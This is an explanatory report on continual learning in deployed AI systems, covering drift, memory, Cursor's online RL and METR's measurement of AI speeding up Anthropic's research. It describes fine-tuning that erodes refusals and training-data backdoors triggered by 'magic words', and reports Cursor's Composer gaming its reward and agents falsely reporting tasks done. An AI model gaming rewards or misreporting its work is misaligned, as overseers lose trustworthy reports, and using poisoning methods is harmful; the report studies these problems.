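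Their alternative is to run copies of the system through long simulated histories before release, test them at intervals, and use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change. They acknowledge that tiny differences in early experience might grow until the predictions fail, as in weather forecasting, and that a rare sequence of inputs might put the system in a state that no simulation reached. Both concerns come from analogies with dynamical systems, and experiments would be needed to show how serious they are for language models.

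Pacchiardi and colleagues also weaken the contrast Barez draws. Products with frozen parameters already adapt through long conversations, stored memories and skill files, so testing the checkpoint alone covers only part of what users encounter. But a developer can read or delete a stored note, while no one can yet inspect a parameter update in the same way.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

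Drift would be less worrying if a model's safety training survived ordinary updates. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether it does by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on different data sets. They gave each model 330 requests that its developer's rules prohibited, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst score. The starting figures vary because each data set came with its own standing instructions.

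| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5 → 31.8% | 0.3 → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5 → 23.9% | 0.6 → 12.1% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0 → 87.3% | 0 → 68.2% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8% | 0.3 → 80.0% |

Adding 250 examples of proper refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate only from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. Adding 1,000 brought no further benefit, with a rate of 22.1 per cent.

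These models are old, but the problem persists. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models that had refused almost every harmful request gave unsafe answers to up to 85.7 per cent of them after training on 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on science questions fell by about 10 per cent, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed most of the damage.

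Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the last layers, where the model turns its internal state into a refusal or an answer. After the harmless training, the final layer's sensitivity to small parameter changes rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. The internal signal for refusing was still there, but the signal for complying had become stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals, much as brief retraining restored the invented biographies that a model seemed to have forgotten. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase cut unsafe answers by 50 per cent without any training. Training with low-rank adapters protected refusals, but less so as the training data grew.

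Other studies found smaller effects. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics still weakened refusals substantially, but less than harmful data did. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage. The studies used different models and settings, and Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Developers therefore cannot predict the effect of a particular update from published figures.

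Wang and colleagues also show which harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. They inserted alarming keywords into innocent requests so that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would refuse them, then trained the model to give the normal helpful answer. The trained model failed to refuse 5 per cent of truly harmful requests when the keywords came in a block at the end of each training request, and 69 per cent when the same four keywords were scattered through the text. This is probably because a model can learn to ignore a block in a fixed place, whereas training on scattered keywords pushes it to refuse less in general. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is large.

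This finding matters for learning from users. People complain when a model refuses an innocent request, and a developer who trains on those complaints teaches the model to answer requests it used to refuse. Even if every example is harmless, the model may become more willing to help with harmful requests.

### Attacks through the training data

An attacker can produce the same effect on purpose. The ten examples of obedience in the table contained nothing toxic, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor a GPT-4 judge flagged them. Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each included three "magic words", mixed with 100 proper refusals. The model then gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 per cent of plain requests and 63.3 per cent of requests with the magic words added. A safety test that doesn't include the magic words can't find a backdoor like this,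 so a developer also has to control where the training data comes from.

In the experiments, the attacker controlled the whole training set. In a shared model that learns from millions of people, ten bad examples would be a tiny fraction of the data and might have no effect. But the attacker could send many more, watch how the model changed and adjust the next batch. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a sequence of innocent-looking chemistry questions that gradually shifts what a model refuses. Personal adapters would stop one user's poisoned data from affecting everyone else, but would also let a malicious user weaken the safeguards on a private copy.

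People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as proof that a model shouldn't learn from strangers. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours, after the chatbot had posted racist and sexist messages, and apologized (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

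How Tay learned is much less clear. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) describes users telling it to "repeat after me" and Tay reposting their words, which requires no learning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* adds that Tay also produced offensive messages of its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" and admitted a critical oversight. The statements quoted in these reports don't explain whether users' messages changed Tay's parameters, entered a store of possible replies or only influenced the current conversation. We therefore can't infer much about online learning from Tay, though it is good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot within hours.

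### Deletion and rollback

Users may also want a model to forget something. If a product keeps a person's medical history in a file, deleting the file removes it. If training has spread the history across shared parameters, the model might reveal it to someone else, and Barez writes that nobody knows how to remove such material reliably. The dependable alternative is to restore a checkpoint from before the training and repeat every later update without that person's data. If the company updates the model daily and the request arrives after 90 days, it has to repeat 90 updates. A personal adapter avoids this problem because the company can delete the whole adapter.

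Rollback has a similar weakness, because returning a continuously updated model to last month's checkpoint removes everything useful it has learned since, along with the fault. The model may then relearn the fault if the same feedback continues. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a course outline, therefore puts recovery before any further learning, and includes saving the state of the learning process as well as the model.

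### Rules for models that change

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a substantial modification to such a system, for example one that screens job applicants, will require a new conformity assessment. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system makes them by learning after its release. A company can therefore get approval for a specified range of changes, but not for open-ended learning.

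The Act treats general-purpose models separately. European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold would cover a major retraining but not training on 100 examples, which can disable refusals with a tiny fraction of that power. Wilf-Townsend argues more broadly that computing thresholds and audits before release both become less reliable if a model gains abilities through use.

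The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. According to *Governance for Continual Learning Systems*, by the research firm Sacra, the maker must state what may change, how it will monitor the changes and how it will keep the device safe. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without applying again for each one. This approach suits a program that measures tumours on scans more than it suits a general chatbot, whose developer could hardly list everything the chatbot might learn.

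Neither approach settles who is responsible when learning goes wrong. In an example from Wilf-Townsend, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to detect it. Freezing the parameters leaves control with the developer, who knows the most about the model, which is a reason to freeze them even where learning would be affordable.

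### A release procedure

Developers can get much of the benefit of learning from use by updating a shared model in batches and testing every batch. The procedure below stops at the first failure. Any retraining produces a new checkpoint, which must restart at the second step. The time this takes adds to what Ord calls the generation time.

1. Prepare a candidate update. Train a copy while users stay on the current model, and record where all the data came from. First check whether the same information would work in the prompt. If the update combines several changes, test them together as well as separately, since GPT-4o's problem appeared only in combination.

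2. Test retention. Run the retention test described earlier on both the candidate and the current model.

3. Test safety, and count individual failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues for limiting how often an update makes a safe answer unsafe, instead of relying on average safety. Suppose the current model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests and the candidate refuses 985. The average has improved, but the candidate may have gained 20 refusals and lost 15, and those 15 could all concern weapons. A clean result has limits too: with no failures in 330 independent tests, the true failure rate could still be about 0.9 per cent. The tests should cover traits such as sycophancy, and a tester's unease should be enough to delay the release.

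4. Release the candidate to a small random group. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. Judge the results partly by measures that played no role in training, such as experts' checks of a sample of answers.

5. Be ready to roll back. Keep the previous checkpoint available, decide beforehand which results will trigger its return, and rehearse the switch. After a rollback, find and remove the data or reward that caused the fault before training the next candidate.

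## How deployed systems learn from use

Between checkpoints, a product can still improve by storing lessons outside the parameters or by changing the parameters for a single task. The table starts with methods that leave the parameters unchanged.

| Method | What the system keeps, and for how long | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | nothing once the conversation ends | the model rereads them in every conversation | the lesson disappears, or the prompt runs out of room |
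| Retrieved documents | the original text, until someone deletes it | a search and a longer prompt | the search misses the passage that matters |
| Written memory and skills | notes, summaries and scripts, until something replaces them | extra model calls to write and organise them | a note is wrong, too general or out of date |
| Test-time training | changed parameters, usually for one task or session | gradient calculations during use | the model learns from noise, or the lesson ends with the session |
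| Periodic retraining | a new checkpoint for everyone, until the next one | collecting data, training and testing | bad feedback, forgetting, or lessons that arrive months late |
| True online learning | a continuous series of parameter changes | training that never stops | the model drifts away from any version that someone has tested |

### How a prompt changes behaviour

Learning from material in the prompt is called in-context learning. Suppose a prompt shows that a company files refund complaints under code K4 and late deliveries under K7, then asks for the code for a complaint about a late parcel. The model can answer K7 even if these codes never appeared in its training. Its attention layers let each token take in information from relevant earlier tokens, so information about K7 reaches the layers that produce the answer.

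Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that this is mathematically equivalent to a temporary change in the weights. Suppose attention passes (1, 0) to the next layer when the model sees only the question, and (1, 2) when it also sees the examples. A unit with weights (3, 1) then outputs 3 without the examples and 5 with them. A unit with weights (5, 1) would output 5 from the question alone, so the examples have the same effect as raising the first weight from 3 to 5. The stored weight is still 3. If W is the layer's weights, a is what attention passes on without the examples and a′ is what it passes on with them, the equivalent change is

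ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (a · a)

This is a rank-1 change, lower in rank than a typical LoRA adapter. It also differs for each input, so a developer can't get a model that has learned the codes just by saving the change. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to deeper layers and more realistic networks, but tests it only on simple regression problems. The equation explains how fixed parameters can act like changed ones, but it also holds for an untrained network, so it doesn't explain why the change is useful.

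### One lesson, from failure to reuse

Written memory carries a lesson from one conversation to the next. Suppose an agent adds an urgent task to a to-do list that accepts priorities from 1 to 4. It assumes that 1 is the highest, but the list then shows the task as "Lowest". The agent writes a note: "In this service, 4 is the highest priority." The memory system saves the note with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A week later, the user asks for another urgent task. The system converts the new request into numbers, finds the note whose numbers match most closely and puts that note in the prompt. The agent now enters 4 because the model learns from the note in context, with no change to its parameters. Reflexion, a 2023 system, improves agents in a similar way.

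The note becomes harmful if the service reverses its scale. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, point out that Todoist's own documentation and two connectors for it already disagree on whether 1 or 4 is the highest priority. They tested six models on small services that changed without warning. When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, agents without experience succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks, mostly by guessing a sensible default. Agents with valid experience always succeeded, but those with experience from before the change succeeded in only 23 per cent. In 92 per cent of the failures, they told the user the task was done.

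Experienced agents often copied a tool's old field name even when the tool's definition clearly listed the new one. This happened whether they used conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes or skills, and the problem grew with the number of earlier tasks. Announcing the update barely helped, while checking the stored result afterwards helped but took more than twice as many model calls.

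Agents can still benefit from memory despite these figures. If a share c of tasks comes after a silent change, the expected success rate with experience is 100 − 77c per cent, which is below the newcomer's 63 per cent only when c is above 0.48. With complete documentation, newcomers succeeded 88 to 100 per cent of the time, so far fewer changes would make old experience do more harm than good. An agent should therefore rely on notes most where the documentation is poor and the tools are stable.

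### What happens as notes accumulate

Some memory systems store raw records of past tasks, while others store lessons that the model has drawn from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared these approaches over ten rounds of memory updates, with the parameters fixed. They tested three models on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all in simulated environments. These are the average success rates on unseen tasks after the tenth round:

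| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with fresh lessons for each task that it then discards | 59.9% |

Memory helped on average, but storing lessons alongside the records made the results worse. In the household tasks, the Llama model succeeded 29.3 per cent of the time without any memory, 54.7 per cent when it discarded its lessons after use, and 26.7 per cent when it kept them.

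Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad lesson leads an agent to act badly, and that the agent later draws the same lesson from the stored record of that action. Deleting the original lesson doesn't remove the records it influenced. The evidence for this cycle is an association between earlier and later lessons, which could have other causes. But *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) also found that agents imitate stored runs that resemble the current task. When the researchers added errors to the starting memory of a driving agent, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs.

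The effect of memory over time varies. Llama's success rate declined in later rounds when it stored both records and lessons, most clearly on the science tasks. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tested programs that guess an agent's next step to save time. On household tasks, their accuracy was 16 per cent without memory, but with memory it rose quickly to about 40 per cent and then levelled off. On a planning test, accuracy was still rising in the second half of the run, from about 24 to 34 per cent. These figures measure correct guesses rather than completed tasks, but they suggest that the benefit of memory levels off quickly when the same few action patterns recur.

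An agent can also retrieve too much. In *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), performance rose as the agent's prompt included more past experiences, then levelled off and sometimes fell as irrelevant ones were added. The agent gained more when a stronger model summarised the experiences. Improvement could therefore compound modestly between generations, because a better model could write better summaries for agents to use. The result doesn't show that one frozen model's summaries keep improving.

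Elaborate memory systems also have to work better than a simple search of the old text. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven memory systems on three sets of questions about past conversations, using three models. A plain search of the raw history, with two rounds of retrieval, scored higher in 90 of the 99 comparisons. Some systems lost facts when they summarised conversations. Others kept the facts but reworded them or scattered them across several notes, which made them harder to find. The test favours searching because many of the questions ask for something a user once said. The results are weaker evidence against libraries of reusable skills, and Alibaba's Recursa made large gains with such a library after retesting every edit.

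A developer who wants an agent to learn through notes should keep the original records, date each lesson and check it against the current tool. Comparing the notes with plain search over the same records would show whether the lessons add anything.

### Changing parameters for one task

Test-time training stores information in a model's parameters while the model is in use. For example, a model might read a long report in sections and take a gradient step after each one to get better at predicting the report's contents. It can then use some of what it read without keeping every token in its cache. Unlike the cache, which grows with the length of the text, the parameters stay the same size.

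Titans, a design from Google researchers, adds a small memory network that updates during use. This network changes more when the input is surprising, and it gradually forgets old material. Another method, E2E-TTT, saves computation by updating only some of the parameters in the last quarter of the network's layers. Updating the whole network to learn from a passage would take roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it once, because calculating the gradients takes about twice as much as reading.

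Saving the changes for each user after the task would bring back the costs of private copies, and saving them for everyone would require the release checks described earlier. The largest Titans model in the original experiments had 760 million parameters, so those experiments don't show how well the method would work in the largest commercial models.

### Cursor's frequent updates

The main example of fast periodic retraining is Cursor, a coding company that updates its Tab model several times a day. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). All the results below are self-reported.

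Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

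The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors.

The learning rule requires reactions to the current model's suggestions, because an updated model may no longer make its predecessor's mistakes. Cursor therefore releases a checkpoint, collects users' reactions to its suggestions and uses them to train the next checkpoint. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to Jain. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, an average of at least 25 million per round, but it doesn't show a suggestion for every request.

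The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Tab interrupted people less often, but these figures don't show that it became better at writing code. GitHub reports in *The road to better completions* that a new completion model for Copilot, a rival to Tab, had a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate.

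Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks, so a single keypress doesn't provide enough feedback to train it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards. Cursor then updates all the weights, tests the new model for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The tests include CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as a set of tasks from real Cursor sessions. The whole process takes about five hours.

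In a test with users, Composer 1.5's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often after this training. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays by 10.3 per cent. The post gives no margins of error, and comparing two versions can't show whether the gains grew from one checkpoint to the next. A five-hour cycle makes Ord's generation time very short, but improvement still levels off if the gains shrink with each cycle.

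Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding training examples with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

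Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, because people notice when their work isn't done. That is plausible for broken tool calls. But the company found the excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate, and GPT-4o's sycophancy shows that users may reward bad behaviour.

Cursor still relies on conventional retraining for larger improvements. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes further pretraining of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed by large-scale RL in simulated versions of Cursor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the next version's improvements to harder tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and new training methods. Training on the synthetic tasks also led to reward hacking. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working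 it out.

Cursor calls its method online RL, but each checkpoint is frozen while people use it, and Composer checkpoints must pass tests before release. The method is therefore closer to very frequent batch retraining than to a model that changes after every conversation. In a January 2026 publication from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading general-purpose models and was still some way off.

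### Why coding suits this method

Programmers accept or reject a Tab suggestion within seconds, and they usually react to Composer's work within an hour. They can often judge the result themselves, and a compiler or test suite provides a further check. Everyone shares one model, so Cursor can pool millions of reactions without paying for a private copy for each user. The company also has fewer unrelated skills to retest after each update because the product does one kind of work.

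A chatbot that gives tax advice has none of these advantages, since an error may be discovered a year later, if at all. Even coding could lose some of its advantage as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge finished work. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that parameter updates will be adopted first in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback, but that notes and revised instructions will spread sooner than parameter updates because people can inspect and reverse them.

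### Is continual learning a bottleneck?

Dwarkesh Patel said he expected human-level AI to arrive later than many people at the leading laboratories do, mainly because models lack continual learning. In a 2025 essay, he described spending over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. The models did some tasks passably but didn't get better at them the way a human assistant would. He argued that employees are valuable largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work. Models that can't do this may fail to replace most office workers even if they score well on isolated tasks.

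Patel also expects a sudden jump once someone solves the problem. Copies of one model could learn thousands of jobs at once and combine what they learned, which people can't do. An AI researcher of this kind could remember why thousands of experiments had failed. But the jump could be a one-off. It would compound only if the pooled experience also made later learning faster or helped produce better learners.

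One reply is that memory and long context may make continual learning unnecessary. A million-token context window holds roughly 750,000 words, more than most new employees read about their job, and agents can search far larger archives. O'Neill and colleagues found that putting facts in the prompt worked much better than training a model on them. Frozen models already write most of Anthropic's merged code, so they can do demanding work without continual learning, although people still direct much of it.

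The disagreement is partly about whether experience can be put into words. Nobody could easily write a note that tells Tab when to stay silent in every situation, yet the model learned something like this from users' reactions. That supports Patel's claim that some skills need practice. But Tab received tens of millions of requests in each round of training, whereas a new colleague can learn from a few corrections. Cursor's method therefore doesn't provide the kind of learning Patel has in mind, which is quick and needs little feedback.

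Another reply is that a suitable learning method may already be close, perhaps one like Titans or its successor Hope. But the published experiments used much smaller models than the leading commercial ones, and success on long documents is only limited evidence that a method would work over months of work. The main obstacle could instead be a lack of suitable training data. Books and web pages rarely show someone trying a task, getting feedback and improving over many attempts. Models trained on more records of such attempts might learn better from their prompts, without any change to their parameters during use.

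To test Patel's claim, researchers could give two copies of a model the same job, budget and feedback for several months. Both would keep notes and searchable records, but only one would update its parameters. If the frozen copy's performance on new tasks levelled off while the other's kept rising, the lack of parameter learning would look like a bottleneck.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

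David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating human data can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They also say that high-quality human data is running out, and propose that agents instead learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years rather than in short conversations.

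They also want rewards to come from the world instead of from a person's opinion of an answer. A health agent, for example, could use measurements of sleep and heart rate, with the user's feedback guiding how it combines them. This would address the weak signal in ordinary conversations, but it can be hard to tell whether the agent caused a change in a measurement. A resting heart rate may fall because of the agent's advice, a new medicine or a holiday. An agent that maximises a measurement may also neglect the user's overall health.

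The strongest example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. The example supports learning from experience, but not necessarily learning after release, because a proof checker can provide the experience during training and the developer can then freeze the model's parameters. The case for updating a deployed model is stronger when what matters can be learned only in use, such as a company's habits or a patient's response to treatment.

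Silver and Sutton suggest that the need for physical experience could act as a natural brake on AI self-improvement. However well an agent reasons, it must wait five years to observe a drug's five-year effects. The brake is much weaker in software, where a test may finish in seconds. Training methods and code could therefore improve quickly while learning in medicine or manufacturing stays slow.

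## How to judge whether each model speeds up the next

A frozen model can help its successor most in software research, by writing code, running experiments and making training data. Researchers can show fairly easily that a model improved one of these steps, but it is much harder to show that the next model arrived sooner as a result, or that the speedup will continue with the model after that.

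### From a faster component to a faster training run

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, used Gemini models to speed up Gemini's own training slightly. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in the code that trains Gemini. This code, called a kernel, ran 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

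Running 1.23 times as fast cut the kernel's running time by about 19 per cent (1 − 1/1.23 = 0.187). If that shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of the run (0.01 / 0.187). Speeding up this kernel could therefore save at most about 5 per cent of the original training time.

Based on figures from Cunningham and colleagues, 1 per cent more training compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. Google would have to cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent about 69 times to halve it. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months. Saving engineers' time may matter more than saving chip time, since AlphaEvolve needed only days to optimise a kernel, which left specialists free to work on the other 95 per cent of the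 training run.

### From more code to more research

Gains in people's output shrink in a similar way. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that, under any standard economic model, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that code is as good per line as it was before 2025 and no wordier.

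Suppose that code and everything else a researcher does are equally important, and that σ is 1 in the earlier model of substitution. Eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8. If AI-written code is twice as wordy, the useful code has only quadrupled, and output doubles. Research also needs experiments. If experiments are as important as the researchers' work and the number of experiments stays fixed, 2.8 times the work yields about 1.7 times the progress. The equal shares are invented, but any step that depends on something other than code will shrink the gain.

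Asking staff how much faster they work gives larger numbers that are harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that Anthropic's earlier figure of fourfold productivity, if taken literally, means the company gains as much from its AI systems as it would from technical staff who did everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

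In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers who estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable reported a median speed-up of 3 times. Many of the tasks that AI speeds up are evidently not worth much. The workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, a smaller increase than in the previous year.

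Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey when it assessed research risks in February. METR (2026) reviewed the assessment that May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A better test would measure how fast the models themselves improve.

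### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR carried out such a test at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes METR's account of its access. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute in each area, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficiently the company trains its models. They also interviewed about 15 employees, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld information in a small number of cases. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

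The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

| Source of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September | at least 1.5 |
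| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR's main figure is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer models that the company had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies them as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The case for a sustained acceleration therefore depends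 heavily on a few models that outsiders can't test.

The figure of 1.4 may mean that other developers have sped up less than Anthropic. But METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. If the index rose by 10 points a year in that period and rises by 19 now, the ratio is 1.9. If a normal rate for that period was 13, the current rate is only about 1.5 times normal.

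METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, but growth at a constant rate produces a constant slope on the index. To make the slope steeper, compute would have had to grow much faster than before. On the Epoch index, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points. If Anthropic's index has a similar scale and used to rise by 15 points a year, doubling that pace through compute alone would require another tenfold increase every year, on top of existing growth. A team with the company's compute figures would be unlikely to miss a change that large.

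Other causes are still possible, such as more staff, more computing power for experiments, better data, or a one-off advance in reinforcement learning. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes played a larger role in late 2025. On that estimate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the figure of 1.9, and the pace without that contribution would have been 1.18 times the old one. AI's extra help since the earlier period would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 divided by 1.18). The same calculation gives 1.4 to 2.1 across METR's confidence interval, but that range does not allow for any error in the 80 per cent.

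This conclusion relies little on staff reports. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Interviewees also said that AI mainly assisted researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

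The index is biased toward well-specified tasks with easily checked answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress on them may overstate progress in general. In a German translation of its text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

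Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit the evidence together. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the 80 per cent figure as an expert judgement that nobody outside the two organisations can reproduce.

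The result still changed some minds. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. They had reasoned that diminishing returns would hold progress back unless some other input grew remarkably fast, as AI labour may be doing.

### Why a doubled pace is not yet compounding

METR's main comparison gives two slopes, one from before October 2025 and one from after it. For improvements to compound, the pace has to keep rising, and it has to rise because of the earlier gains. The invented figures below show three ways in which an index that used to gain 10 points a year could continue after a year in which it gained 19:

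| Points gained | One-off step | Fading gains | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each earlier year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Past year | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Next year | 19 | 24 | 36 |
| Year after that | 19 | 26 | 69 |

The first column shows what to expect if researchers switched to coding agents once and gained nothing more from better ones. In the second, each new model adds half as much to the pace as the one before. Both fit the two slopes as well as the third column does.

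The successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are weak evidence of a rising pace, because they came out within weeks of one another, share most of their data, and all lie within METR's confidence interval. A better check would use the same analysis each time, fix in advance which models to include, and compare the slope for late 2026 with the slope for late 2027.

Even a third, steeper slope could come from hiring or from buying more chips for experiments. To isolate the effect of better models, a laboratory could run its own version of the swap test, in which some research teams use the newest model for two months and others use the previous one, with the same number of people and chips. If the teams with the newer model found more improvements, and this advantage grew from one generation to the next, the laboratory would have direct evidence of compounding. The trial would also measure the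 gain estimated at 12-fold in self-reports.

The choice of scale can create or remove an acceleration as well. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130. The yearly gain has doubled from 10 to 20. Now convert each score I into a new score J:

J = log₂((I − 90) / 10)

The models score 0, 1 and 2 on this scale, so the gain is the same every year. Both scales rank the models in the same order, so we can't use the ranking to decide which scale is right. To claim that progress is accelerating, we need a scale on which a one-point gain represents the same amount of improvement at the top as at the bottom.

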